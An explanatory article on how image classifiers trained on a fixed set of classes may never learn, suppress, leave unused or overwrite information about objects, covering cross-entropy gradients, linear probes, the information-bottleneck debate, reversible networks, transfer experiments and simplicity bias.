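# How training an image classifier on one fixed set of classes can discard other knowledge about the objects

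## How an image classifier is trained, and four ways knowledge can be missing

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, called the class set. The class set can be as short as "dog" and "cat" or have thousands of entries. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled photographs and not by a programmer. Training rewards the network only for giving the correct class a high score. A photograph of a dog also shows the animal's age, its posture, the state of its coat and the room it is lying in, but the label "dog" records none of this. A correct label therefore doesn't show whether the network has kept any of this other information, or in what form.

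### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes). Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a photo of a dog enters the network as 150,528 numbers.

The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. A feature is a property of the image that the network computes in this way, such as a response to pointed ears. A layer's representation of an image is the whole list of numbers it produces for that image. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, a layer slides small grids of weights across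 the image, so a pattern gets the same response wherever it occurs. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures and deeper ones to parts of objects, according to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026). For the dog, early layers would respond to the outline of the fur and deeper ones to an ear or a muzzle. The newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and lets every patch exchange information with every other at each layer.

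The network condenses all this into a short list of numbers at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. In ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, the list has 512 entries. The final layer then computes a score for each class, called the logit, as a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant. A slide from Stanford's CS231n course (2025) shows this calculation for a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so its score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. "Cat" scores −96.8 and "ship" about 61, so "dog" has the highest score and is the answer. A real network does the same calculation on its penultimate representation, whose entries are more useful than pixel brightness.

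A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026), which applies a ResNet-18 to malicious software, gives the usual formula, in which z_c is the logit of class c:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logits are 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat", the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and under 1%. The class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label.

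### Training, ImageNet and reuse

Before training, the network's weights are random and its predictions are guesses. Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps. The training program runs a batch of labelled photos through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct classes low probabilities. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Because a large network can memorise its training photos, researchers measure accuracy on held-out images, which are not used in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of those images for which the highest-scoring class matches the label.

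The photographs very often come from ImageNet, a database arranged by the entries of WordNet, a hierarchy of English concepts. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. But a "model trained on ImageNet" has typically been trained on a much smaller benchmark from 2012, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the benchmark was made. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, and each image has one label. No class contains another, so the list has no entry for "dog" but has 120 breeds of dog, many of which the organisers added in 2012 to test finer distinctions. The organisers gathered candidate pictures by sending class names to image search engines, then paid online workers to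 vote on whether each picture showed the named object. They did not ask the workers what else was in the picture, so a photograph labelled "whippet" might also show a sofa that the label doesn't record.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) later relabelled the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, using trained annotators and revised class definitions. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the class set. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and the official label for these usually reflects the search query that retrieved the image.

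This affects what an accuracy figure means. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that EVA-02, which it calls the best-performing model on the benchmark, matches the original labels on 91.33% of the images that show at least one listed class. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, matches them on 72.54%. But on the 2,763 images where the researchers found a single valid label that contradicts the original, EVA-02 gives the corrected label 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 gives it 46% of the time. These images are hard for any model, but the reversal suggests that some of a specialised classifier's lead comes from fitting patterns particular to one set of labels. ImageNet is still the usual benchmark, and new designs such as *VisionHOPE* (2026) are still trained from random weights on the same 1,000 classes and evaluated by top-1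 accuracy.

Few people need exactly those 1,000 classes, and much of the value of an ImageNet network lies in transfer, which means reusing it for classes or tasks outside its training. The simplest method is to replace the final layer and train only the new one, keeping the penultimate representation fixed. Telling cats from trucks this way should be easy, because the original classes include several kinds of each. A task that depends on something the original labels never required is a harder test of what training left in the penultimate representation. Another method, fine-tuning, continues training the older weights on the new task, which changes the representation itself.

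### Reading a representation with a linear probe

The standard way to find out what a representation holds is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts some property of the image from the representation, while keeping the network's weights frozen. To test for collars, for example, a researcher runs 1,000 photos of dogs through a trained network, stores each photo's representation, labels by hand which dogs have collars, and trains the probe on 800 of the photos. The probe can learn only a weighted sum and a threshold. If each representation had just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, the rule might be "collar if 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 is above zero". A photo at (2, 1) scores 2, which means "collar", and a photo at (0.5, 1) scores −1, which means "no collar". If the rule does better than chance on the remaining 200 photos, the collar is decodable from that layer's representation.

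Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points along a network. They trained probes to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes at different depths of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. The error was 99% at the pixels, 76% after the seventh of sixteen blocks and 31% after the last. (They averaged each channel over the image to keep the probes small, which puts the early layers at some disadvantage.) Information about the picture can only stay the same or shrink as it passes through the network, because each layer works only from the previous layer's output. The error falls because later layers arrange the information so that a linear probe can use it more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same file shown as raw code.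 The code contains everything in the photograph, but it would not help a person recognize the lion in time to run.

So a failed linear probe shows only that a property is not linearly readable at that layer, and the property may still be present. Suppose dogs with collars lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-number representation, and dogs without collars lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line gets more than three of the four groups right, but the product h₁h₂ is positive for dogs with collars and negative for dogs without. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%, which showed that the network had encoded the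 position in those terms instead.

More flexible probes, which have nonlinear layers, can detect some of the information that a linear probe misses. However, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a powerful enough probe may succeed through its own computation, in which case the result is evidence about the probe rather than the classifier.

A successful probe means little unless the same probe has also been tried on the same network before training. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation in which linear probes had to recover two hidden quantities from a network with random, untrained weights. The probes recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Alain and Bengio had earlier found a similar effect in a small network for handwritten digits, where the layers cut the probe's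 error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained.

A probe may also be able to read a feature that plays no part in the network's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, therefore treats probe accuracy as correlational evidence. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. To show that a network uses a representation, a researcher has to alter the representation and check that the output changes to match.

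### Four senses of "discard"

The claim that a classifier discards knowledge its labels do not require can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A network may have *never learned* a feature. For example, a network trained only to tell dogs from cars may compute nothing about how a dog carries its tail. A linear probe for such a feature should do no better on the trained network than on the same network with random weights, but the result would be the same if the network had learned the feature in a form that no linear probe can read.

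Knowledge may be *suppressed*, meaning that it is readable before training and less readable afterwards. For example, the colour of a dog's coat might be quite readable from a network's random initial layers, then become less so as the network trains on classes that each include dogs of every colour. Detecting suppression requires measuring at both the start and the end of training, because a low score at the end could also mean that the feature was never readable.

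The knowledge may be *unused*, meaning that it is present in the network but has no effect on the output. For example, a probe might find the collar in the penultimate layer even though changing that part of the representation does not change the scores for "dog" and "cat". With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, which is one weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the representation. Changes that preserve this sum do not affect the output, so 511 independent directions can carry other information. With C classes, the output can depend on at most C − 1 directions, so with 1,000 classes all 512 may matter.

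Finally, a feature may be *overwritten*, which means the network learned it earlier and further training destroyed it. A network that could tell a whippet from a greyhound may lose that ability after being retrained to sort dogs from cats. Probe scores fall in both overwriting and suppression, but a suppressed feature was already present in the random weights before any training, while an overwritten one took data and computing to learn.

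The remedies differ too. An unused feature needs only a new final layer, which takes little compute to train. An overwritten feature can be recovered from a saved copy of the earlier weights, if one exists. A feature that was never learned requires new training, with labels or some other signal that makes it worth computing. The same property can also fall into different categories at different layers, such as when it is readable halfway through the network but lost by the penultimate layer. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of images.

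Accuracy on held-out photos does not distinguish among the four kinds of loss. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) rendered 3D models of ImageNet objects under controlled cameras, lights and backgrounds and tested 20 networks on the results. Camera distance and elevation were the main causes of failure regardless of a network's ImageNet score, and the networks' sensitivities differed in ways not reflected in their scores. So it is an open question which of the four losses occur in trained classifiers, how strong each of them is, and what follows for the claim that an accurate classifier understands what it classifies.

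## What the classification loss rewards, and what gradient descent builds from it

Cross-entropy depends only on a photo's logits and its label, so a property of the photo can affect the loss only by changing a logit. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether a network also discards information that the loss doesn't reward.

### Cross-entropy and its gradient

For a photo whose correct class is y, cross-entropy is

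L = −log p(y) = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

with natural logarithms. Raising the correct logit lowers the loss, and raising any other logit increases it. Calculus gives the exact rate for each class c:

∂L/∂z_c = p(c) − t(c)

Here t(c), the target, is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the correct logit in proportion to how far the correct class's probability is below 1, and lowers each wrong logit in proportion to the probability assigned to that class. The table shows this for one photo of a dog over the course of training with three classes.

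| Stage | Logits (dog, wolf, cat) | Probabilities | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | −0.667, +0.333, +0.333 |
| Partly trained | 5, 3, 0 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 0.13 | −0.124, +0.118, +0.006 |
| Well trained | 10, 3, 0 | 0.9990, 0.0009, 0.00005 | 0.001 | −0.0010, +0.0009, +0.00005 |

The gradient on the "dog" logit is about 700 times smaller in the last row than in the first. It never reaches zero, because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1, but a photo that the network already classifies with 99.9% confidence contributes almost nothing to the next update. Photos that it gets wrong contribute far more. If the animal in the middle row were really a wolf, the gradient on the "wolf" logit would be −0.88, seven times the size of the largest gradient now in that row. So if pointed ears are already enough to classify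 most photos confidently, a second useful feature can reduce the loss only slightly. This is one way that learning one predictive feature can keep a network from learning others.

The same numbers determine how training changes the features underneath. If w_{c,k} is the weight of feature k in the score of class c, the gradient for that feature is the sum over classes of (p(c) − t(c)) × w_{c,k}. Suppose a response to ear shape has weights of 2, −1 and −1 for "dog", "wolf" and "cat", and a response to overall brightness has a weight of 0.5 for all three. With the gradient from the first row, the gradient for ear shape is 2 × (−0.667) − 0.333 − 0.333 = −2, so gradient descent strengthens the ear response on this photo. The gradient for brightness is 0.5 × (−0.667 + 0.333 + 0.333) = 0. The loss therefore doesn't push gradient descent to sharpen or remove a feature that adds equally to every logit.

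### How much a label specifies

Information theory gives a rough measure of how little information a classifier needs to keep from an image to predict its label. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label from 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and a choice between "dog" and "cat" carries at most 1 bit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million raw bits (150,528 numbers of 8 bits each), about 120,000 times as many as the 1,000-class label. All 1,281,167 training labels in the ImageNet benchmark together carry at most 12.8 million bits, about as many as eleven of these uncompressed images.

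The comparison shows how little of a picture the labels specify, but we can infer much less from it about what a trained network holds. The figure of 1.2 million bits overstates the content of a photo, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar and some of the variation is camera noise. A network also has to compute much more than 10 bits to reach its answer, because it can't tell a whippet from a greyhound without first working out something about size and build. And a system can hold much more information than it outputs. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, cite estimates that people recognize only about 40 bits of visual information per second out of a stream of about a megabyte per second. We can't infer from that ratio, roughly 200,000 to 1, what a person has stored about a scene.

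### Sufficient and minimal representations

Two terms from statistics separate what a classifier needs from what it may keep. Both rest on mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Let X be an image, Y its label and T a representation of the image. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. T is sufficient if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), which means it keeps all the information in the image about the label. It is also minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient representation, which makes it the simplest one.

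Suppose each photo in a collection shows a dog or a cat, with a black or white coat, indoors or outdoors, and all eight combinations are equally common. The image then carries 3 bits and the label "dog" or "cat" carries 1. A representation that keeps all 3 bits is sufficient for predicting the label, and so is one that records species and coat. One that records only the species is both sufficient and minimal, but one that records only the coat is not sufficient.

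The first three of these representations allow exactly the same lowest cross-entropy, as long as the layers above can read the species from them. The loss contains no charge for the extra bits. A different objective, the information bottleneck, does contain one. In the form given by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, it asks for the representation that minimises

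I(X;T) − λ I(T;Y)

where the constant λ sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the image. Ordinary classifier training has no counterpart to the first term. Many training programs do add weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, and this can slowly shrink weights that nothing else supports. But it charges for the size of the weights and not for the information that passes through them.

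### A classifier that keeps everything until the end

A network might still have to discard information to classify well, whether or not the loss penalizes keeping it. Many researchers in 2018 believed it did, partly because they had found it hard to reconstruct photos from the deep layers of ordinary networks. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested this in *i-RevNet* by building a classifier that cannot discard any information before its final stage.

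Each block of an i-RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b. It passes b on unchanged and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is a group of ordinary convolutional layers. Because b is still available, one can compute F(b) again and subtract it to recover a, even if F itself is not reversible. For example, squaring is not reversible because it loses a number's sign. If F squares its input, a = 3 and b = 2, the block outputs 3 + 2² = 7 and 2, and 7 − 2² = 3 recovers a. Ordinary networks also shrink the image, for example by keeping the largest of four neighbouring values and dropping the other three. An i-RevNet instead moves the four values into separate channels, which reduces the width and height while keeping all four values.

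The larger of the two versions had a top-1 error of 24.7% on ImageNet, matching the ResNet-50 it was compared with, but it used 181 million weights to the ResNet's 26 million. The smaller version had 29 million weights and an error of 26.7%, compared with 25.2% for a partly reversible network of about the same size. The smaller version's training loss fell along nearly the same curve as the ResNet's. When Jacobsen and colleagues ran it backwards from its last convolutional layer, they recovered the ImageNet validation photos with a relative error of about 3 in a million, close to the computer's rounding error.

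Reversible transformations preserve mutual information, so each of these layers carries exactly as much information about the photo as the pixels do. Cross-entropy therefore allows a classifier to lose knowledge it doesn't need for predicting the labels, but doesn't require it to.

Two qualifications matter for reuse. The network averages its last convolutional output over all image positions before computing the logits. In the smaller version this reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072, so the layer normally reused for other tasks is not reversible. The projection onto the classes discards more, which is why very different images can share the same logits. Even before this averaging, the information is spread unevenly. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the representation responds to small changes in a photo. Out of more than 150,000 independent directions of change, 1,000 accounted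 for 80% of the total response and 10,000 for 97%. An exact inverse can recover a detail from a direction in which the representation barely changes, but a linear probe trained on a few hundred noisy examples may well miss it.

### The dispute over a compression phase

An i-RevNet keeps information because its layers are invertible by design. Ordinary networks don't have this constraint, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that gradient descent actively removes irrelevant information from them, even though the loss does not reward this. If this were true in general, training alone would produce a nearly minimal representation.

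Their main experiment used a small network with 12 binary inputs, and a rule divided the 4,096 possible input patterns into two classes. The hidden layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. They repeated the training 50 times from different random weights and plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label.

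The plots showed two phases. The layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over thousands more. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of training on small batches. Once the errors are small, the average gradient is weaker than its variation from batch to batch, and the weights drift at random among settings that fit the data equally well. They argued that this drift favours compressed representations, and that the compression explains why deep networks do well on new data. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

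Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the plots and traced the second phase mainly to the combination of tanh and bins. Take a single unit that computes tanh(wx) for the inputs x = 1 and x = 2. With w = 0.5, the outputs are 0.46 and 0.76, which lie in different bins. With w = 5, they are 0.99991 and 0.999999996. A computer could still tell the inputs apart from these outputs, but both fall in the top bin, so the estimated information falls. Weights tend to grow during training, which pushes more outputs into the two outermost bins. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and is used in most image classifiers, the information about the input rose throughout training and the second phase disappeared.

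They also tested whether randomness in the training steps causes compression and whether compression improves performance on new data. Tanh networks compressed just as much when trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness. Some networks compressed and did poorly on new data, while others did well without compressing. Compression is also hard to measure. In a network that adds no noise and has continuous inputs, the true mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is generally infinite, so any finite figure depends on bins or noise that the researcher has added.

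In another experiment in the same paper, Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the answer and 70 were irrelevant. The hidden layer's total information about the input rose during training, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and then shrank while the network was still learning to use the other 30. So a network can lose irrelevant information without an overall compression phase, and measuring total information will not reveal the loss.

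The general claim remains unsettled. Spiridonov and colleagues, reviewing the studies since then, list one from 2019 that found compression with ReLU when the task included irrelevant information, and another that found both phases in VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. They also list a 2022 meta-analysis, which concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the result. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the findings on the compression phase as inconsistent and the phase's link to performance on new data as doubtful. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports clear compression phases where the standard theory fails to show them, but it reformulates the theory to get them, so its result doesn't show that the original claim was right.

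Other recent work studies the spread of representations within a class, which is easier to measure than total information. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that this spread sets an upper limit on the redundant information that the compression phase removes. The spread shrinks late in training, when images of the same class get nearly identical penultimate representations, which is called neural collapse. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also describes cross-entropy as producing neural collapse and suppressing other information about the class.

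Spiridonov and colleagues test how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output, which avoids estimating mutual information. They train a decoder for each layer on the small patches of input that the layer processes, and report the share of the patches' variance that it recovers on new images. In seven of the nine ImageNet-trained networks they tested, this share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, excluding layers that process only one position at a time. These losses occur at individual layers, so they accumulate through the network.

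Most of the pattern, however, follows from the shape of the layers. Recovery was poor in layers that had to fit varied input into few output channels and almost perfect in layers with spare capacity, regardless of depth. Layers with random weights also lost information, and the gap between trained and random layers varied across architectures. A larger decoder recovered more from the narrow layers, so the percentages are lower bounds. Part of what an ordinary classifier has lost by its last layers is therefore due to its architecture rather than the labels.

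### What one step of training adds

These measurements show how much information a layer holds, but not which differences between images became easier to read because of training. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify those differences exactly for a very simple case, a two-layer network after one step of gradient descent.

Let X be a table with one row for each of n training images, and let y list their labels, coded +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The first layer has random weights W₀ and computes a hidden representation F₀(x) = σ(W₀ᵀx), where σ is a nonlinear function such as a shifted ReLU. A second layer with random weights a turns this representation into one output. Yoo and colleagues use squared error instead of cross-entropy, which changes little for the first step. If the output starts at zero, the gradient at the output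 is −1 for the first class and +1 for the second with squared error, and −½ and +½ with cross-entropy, so in both cases it is proportional to the label with its sign reversed.

The authors prove that for a large network the step changes the first layer's weights by almost exactly c₁βaᵀ, where c₁ is a constant that depends on σ and

β = (1/n) Xᵀy

The spike direction, β, is the average of the training images after each is multiplied by its label. With equal numbers of images in each class, β is half the difference between the average images of the two classes. Every hidden unit moves along β, and its random output weight determines how far and which way.

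Suppose that three numbers describe each animal: ear shape, coat colour and position in the picture. Cats have the mean (1, 0.5, 0) and dogs the mean (−1, 0.5, 0). With cats labelled +1 and dogs −1, the spike direction is

β = ½ [(1, 0.5, 0) − (−1, 0.5, 0)] = (1, 0, 0)

Coat colour and position vary among cats and among dogs, but each has the same average in both classes, so they cancel and only ear shape is left.

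Suppose one hidden unit starts with random weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and an output weight of 0.6. For a shifted ReLU, c₁ is 0.5, so the step adds 0.5 × 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.3, 0, 0) and the new weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0.1). The step increases the difference between the weighted sums for the average cat and the average dog from 0.4 to 1.0. The difference between the weighted sums for a black dog at (−1, 0, 0) and a white dog at (−1, 1, 0) stays at 0.5.

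Yoo and colleagues show that the same division holds for the whole representation. After the step, the representation is mainly the sum of the initial random features and a learned part that depends on the image x only through the number βᵀx. If two images have the same βᵀx, the learned part is the same for both, so any distance between their representations comes from the initial random features.

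Of the four kinds of loss, this is the one in which the network never learned the feature. Coat colour is as easy to read from the random part as before, so the step has not suppressed it. But in the example, the coat difference was larger than the ear difference before the step and is half as large as it afterwards, so the distance between two animals' representations now mostly reflects their ears.

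The result also depends on which photos are in the training set. If the cats happened to be lighter, with average coat values of 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for dogs, the spike direction would be (1, 0.3, 0) and the network would start to learn coat colour, even though the task is only to tell cats from dogs. With more than two classes, there is a spike direction for every pair. These are all differences between class averages, so K classes give at most K − 1 independent directions.

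### Tests on unseen classes

The analysis also predicts how the network represents classes that were not in the training set. Suppose the network that learned cats and dogs is shown foxes and lynxes, which both have pointed ears and therefore a high value of βᵀx. Its training on cats and dogs draws the foxes' representations together, which makes them easier to recognise as a group, but it draws the lynxes' representations to the same place. Two new classes separate well if they fall on opposite sides of the old distinction, and become harder to tell apart as they align more strongly with the same side. Simulations with artificial data matched both predictions.

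Yoo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on four collections of real photographs: cars (CAR), birds (CUB), products from online shops (SOP) and clothing (ISC). They then tested the representations on classes left out of training, using Recall@1, the share of test photos whose nearest neighbour in the representation belongs to the same class. The table gives the percentages for ResNet-50 networks that had first been trained on ImageNet.

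| Trained on | New cars | New birds | New products | New clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 92.7 | 19.8 | 42.0 | 22.4 |
| Birds | 43.9 | 64.1 | 48.4 | 25.2 |
| Products | 49.9 | 28.7 | 63.8 | 36.6 |
| Clothing | 24.5 | 14.8 | 54.5 | 86.7 |

The columns differ in difficulty, so the fair comparison is down each column. In each column, the best network was trained on the same kind of object. This held in 29 of 32 comparisons across all the networks. Two of the three exceptions involved birds and a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. When trained on birds alone, that network found the right neighbour for 6.6% of new birds, while the network trained on products did so for 9.8%. The bird-trained network had apparently learned too little for the match between training and test objects to help. A low score in the table may partly reflect the loss of features that the network had learned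 from ImageNet.

A further experiment added ImageNet classes to the training set. For a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on cars, adding 40 classes of vehicle raised Recall@1 on new cars from 27.0% to 44.9%. Adding all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include those 40, raised it only to 31.6%. This fits the theory, in which learning to distinguish two kinds of mushroom adds a direction along which cars hardly differ. But for ResNet-50 networks trained from random weights, the full 1,000 classes gave the best results on cars, birds and clothing, although the clothing score varied widely between runs. The paper's broader claim that unrelated classes bring no clear advantage is therefore too strong for networks trained from random weights.

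Yoo and colleagues also tested the prediction about new classes that fall on the same side. They identified the training class that the network most often assigned to each new class, and kept only one new class for each training class. In about four-fifths of 64 comparisons, this gave a higher Recall@1 than removing the same number of classes at random. The average gain is given as 2.31 percentage points in the main text and 1.73 in an appendix; the averages in the detailed tables agree with the main text's figure.

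Labels from unrelated classes can even be worse than no labels. In *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance*, Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023) tested how well networks sort unlabelled photos into new classes with the help of labelled photos from other classes. They used 240 ImageNet classes in 30 broader groups, so the labelled and unlabelled classes could come from the same group, such as fruit, or from different groups, such as flowers and fruit. When the groups differed, networks that used the labels sometimes did worse than self-supervised networks, which learn from the images alone.

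The experiments on photographs support the idea that similarity matters, but they don't test the formula for β. They use the kind of object as a stand-in for alignment with the spike directions, and they train networks with many layers for thousands of steps. The first step is a poor predictor of what such a network ends up learning. If the inputs are pixels, β is the average cat photo minus the average dog photo, which is mostly a blur. Ear shape was an input in the example above, but a real network has to construct it over many steps and layers. Averages also miss some useful differences. If half the cats appeared at the left edge of the picture and half at the right, with all the dogs in the middle, the average position would be the same for both animals. β would then give position no weight, even though position would identify the animal perfectly.

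Later steps also follow a different rule, because the label y in the formula stands for the errors of an untrained network. As training goes on, prediction minus target shrinks towards zero for the photos the network has learned, so the direction of each new step comes mainly from the photos it still gets wrong. When Yoo and colleagues simulated longer training and networks of three and four layers, new classes still formed tighter groups the more they resembled the training classes. The separation between new classes usually improved as well, but it got worse in some of the longer runs and deeper networks.

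## Why one sufficient feature can crowd out the others

Most photographs contain several clues to their label. Dogs differ from cats in their ears, muzzles and posture, and often in the places where people photograph them. The loss doesn't depend on which clue led to the answer, so a network could learn all of these or only one. This is hard to study with photographs because nobody knows exactly which features they contain or how well each one predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, therefore created images in which they controlled both.

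### Images with known features

Each image in Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature set shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They drew 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, at random positions and angles. Their Navon set shows large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small Fs. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

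They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and shallower convolutional network, to name one feature while the others varied independently of the label. A network trained to name colours, for example, was then tested on shapes or textures that were absent from its training images. They used linear probes to measure how well each feature could be decoded from the last layers of the trained networks and of networks with random weights.

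AlexNet preserved much of the information about the images even with random weights. Probes on its last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately, but accuracy for all three was above the 14% expected from guessing. On the Navon images, probes on the same layer identified the large letter and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

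Training made the target feature easier to decode, except where decoding was already perfect. The other features became harder to decode than they had been with random weights, though accuracy stayed above chance. A linear probe could therefore decode shape less accurately from a network trained to classify colours than from an untrained one. The one-step theory of Yoo and colleagues doesn't predict this partial suppression, because in that theory the random features stay in place and the network only adds to them. Hermann and Lampinen trained for 90 epochs with a small weight decay, and the random features evidently changed during that time.

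They also compared which pairs of images each network represented as similar. By this measure, a network trained on one feature was more like an untrained network than like one trained on a different feature.

### When two features predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. If every triangle is red, every trapezoid orange and so on, a network can reach perfect accuracy from either shape or colour. The probes used images in which the features varied independently, so they could measure each one separately. After this training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. In two of the layers, shape was even less decodable than before training, although it predicted every label. When shape and texture predicted the label equally well, shape was more decodable. In ResNet-50, too,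 colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture, and the untrained networks had the same order.

Training usually suppressed a second feature even when it correlated with the target. The researchers varied how often the feature matched the target, from 10% of images, which is chance level, to 90%. The suppression was roughly the same at most of these levels, and training strengthened the feature slightly only at 90%.

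Another experiment used strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the digits can compute. The other 16 contained a hard feature, which depends on whether exactly one of two particular digits is a 1 and which no weighted sum can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, a small network still relied mainly on the easy feature, which made it less accurate.

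The probes could decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes recovered little more than linear ones. Yet a probe could still read individual input digits from the last hidden layer about 80% of the time. The network had kept much of the input but had never learned to combine the digits into the hard feature. The experiment used only 256 training examples and no images, so we can't infer from it how much accuracy a photo classifier would lose in this way.

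### A bias towards simple features

These results suggest that networks learn whichever feature is easiest to compute, but "easy" has to be defined without reference to which feature the network ends up learning. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature alone. The boundary needs only one piece if every dog has a value above zero and every cat a value below, but four if dogs and cats alternate in five bands along the scale.

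In their clearest test, Shah and colleagues joined two small pictures into one. In the first class a handwritten 0 sat above a photo of a car, and in the second a handwritten 1 sat above a photo of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the digits are much simpler to tell apart. They trained four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, and then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The networks did no better than guessing when the digits were replaced, but replacing the vehicles changed neither their accuracy nor the distribution of their logits. One of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone, so the networks could have learned to tell the vehicles apart.

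The bias persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In an artificial dataset with 50 features, one simple feature could predict the class with 95% accuracy. Each of the others could predict it with 100% accuracy, but the classes alternated across seven bands of the feature's values. Small networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% on new examples. Networks trained with it reached about 95%, and scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance. These networks classified more than 98% of their training examples correctly, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions to the simple feature in a way that did not carry over to new data. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help, because they all relied on the same simple feature.

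These experiments measured only the output, so the networks may have learned about the vehicles without using that knowledge. The images are also unusual, since few photographs consist of two separate pictures that each determine the label. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that researchers had mostly shown the bias on such partly synthetic data because features are easier to define there. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

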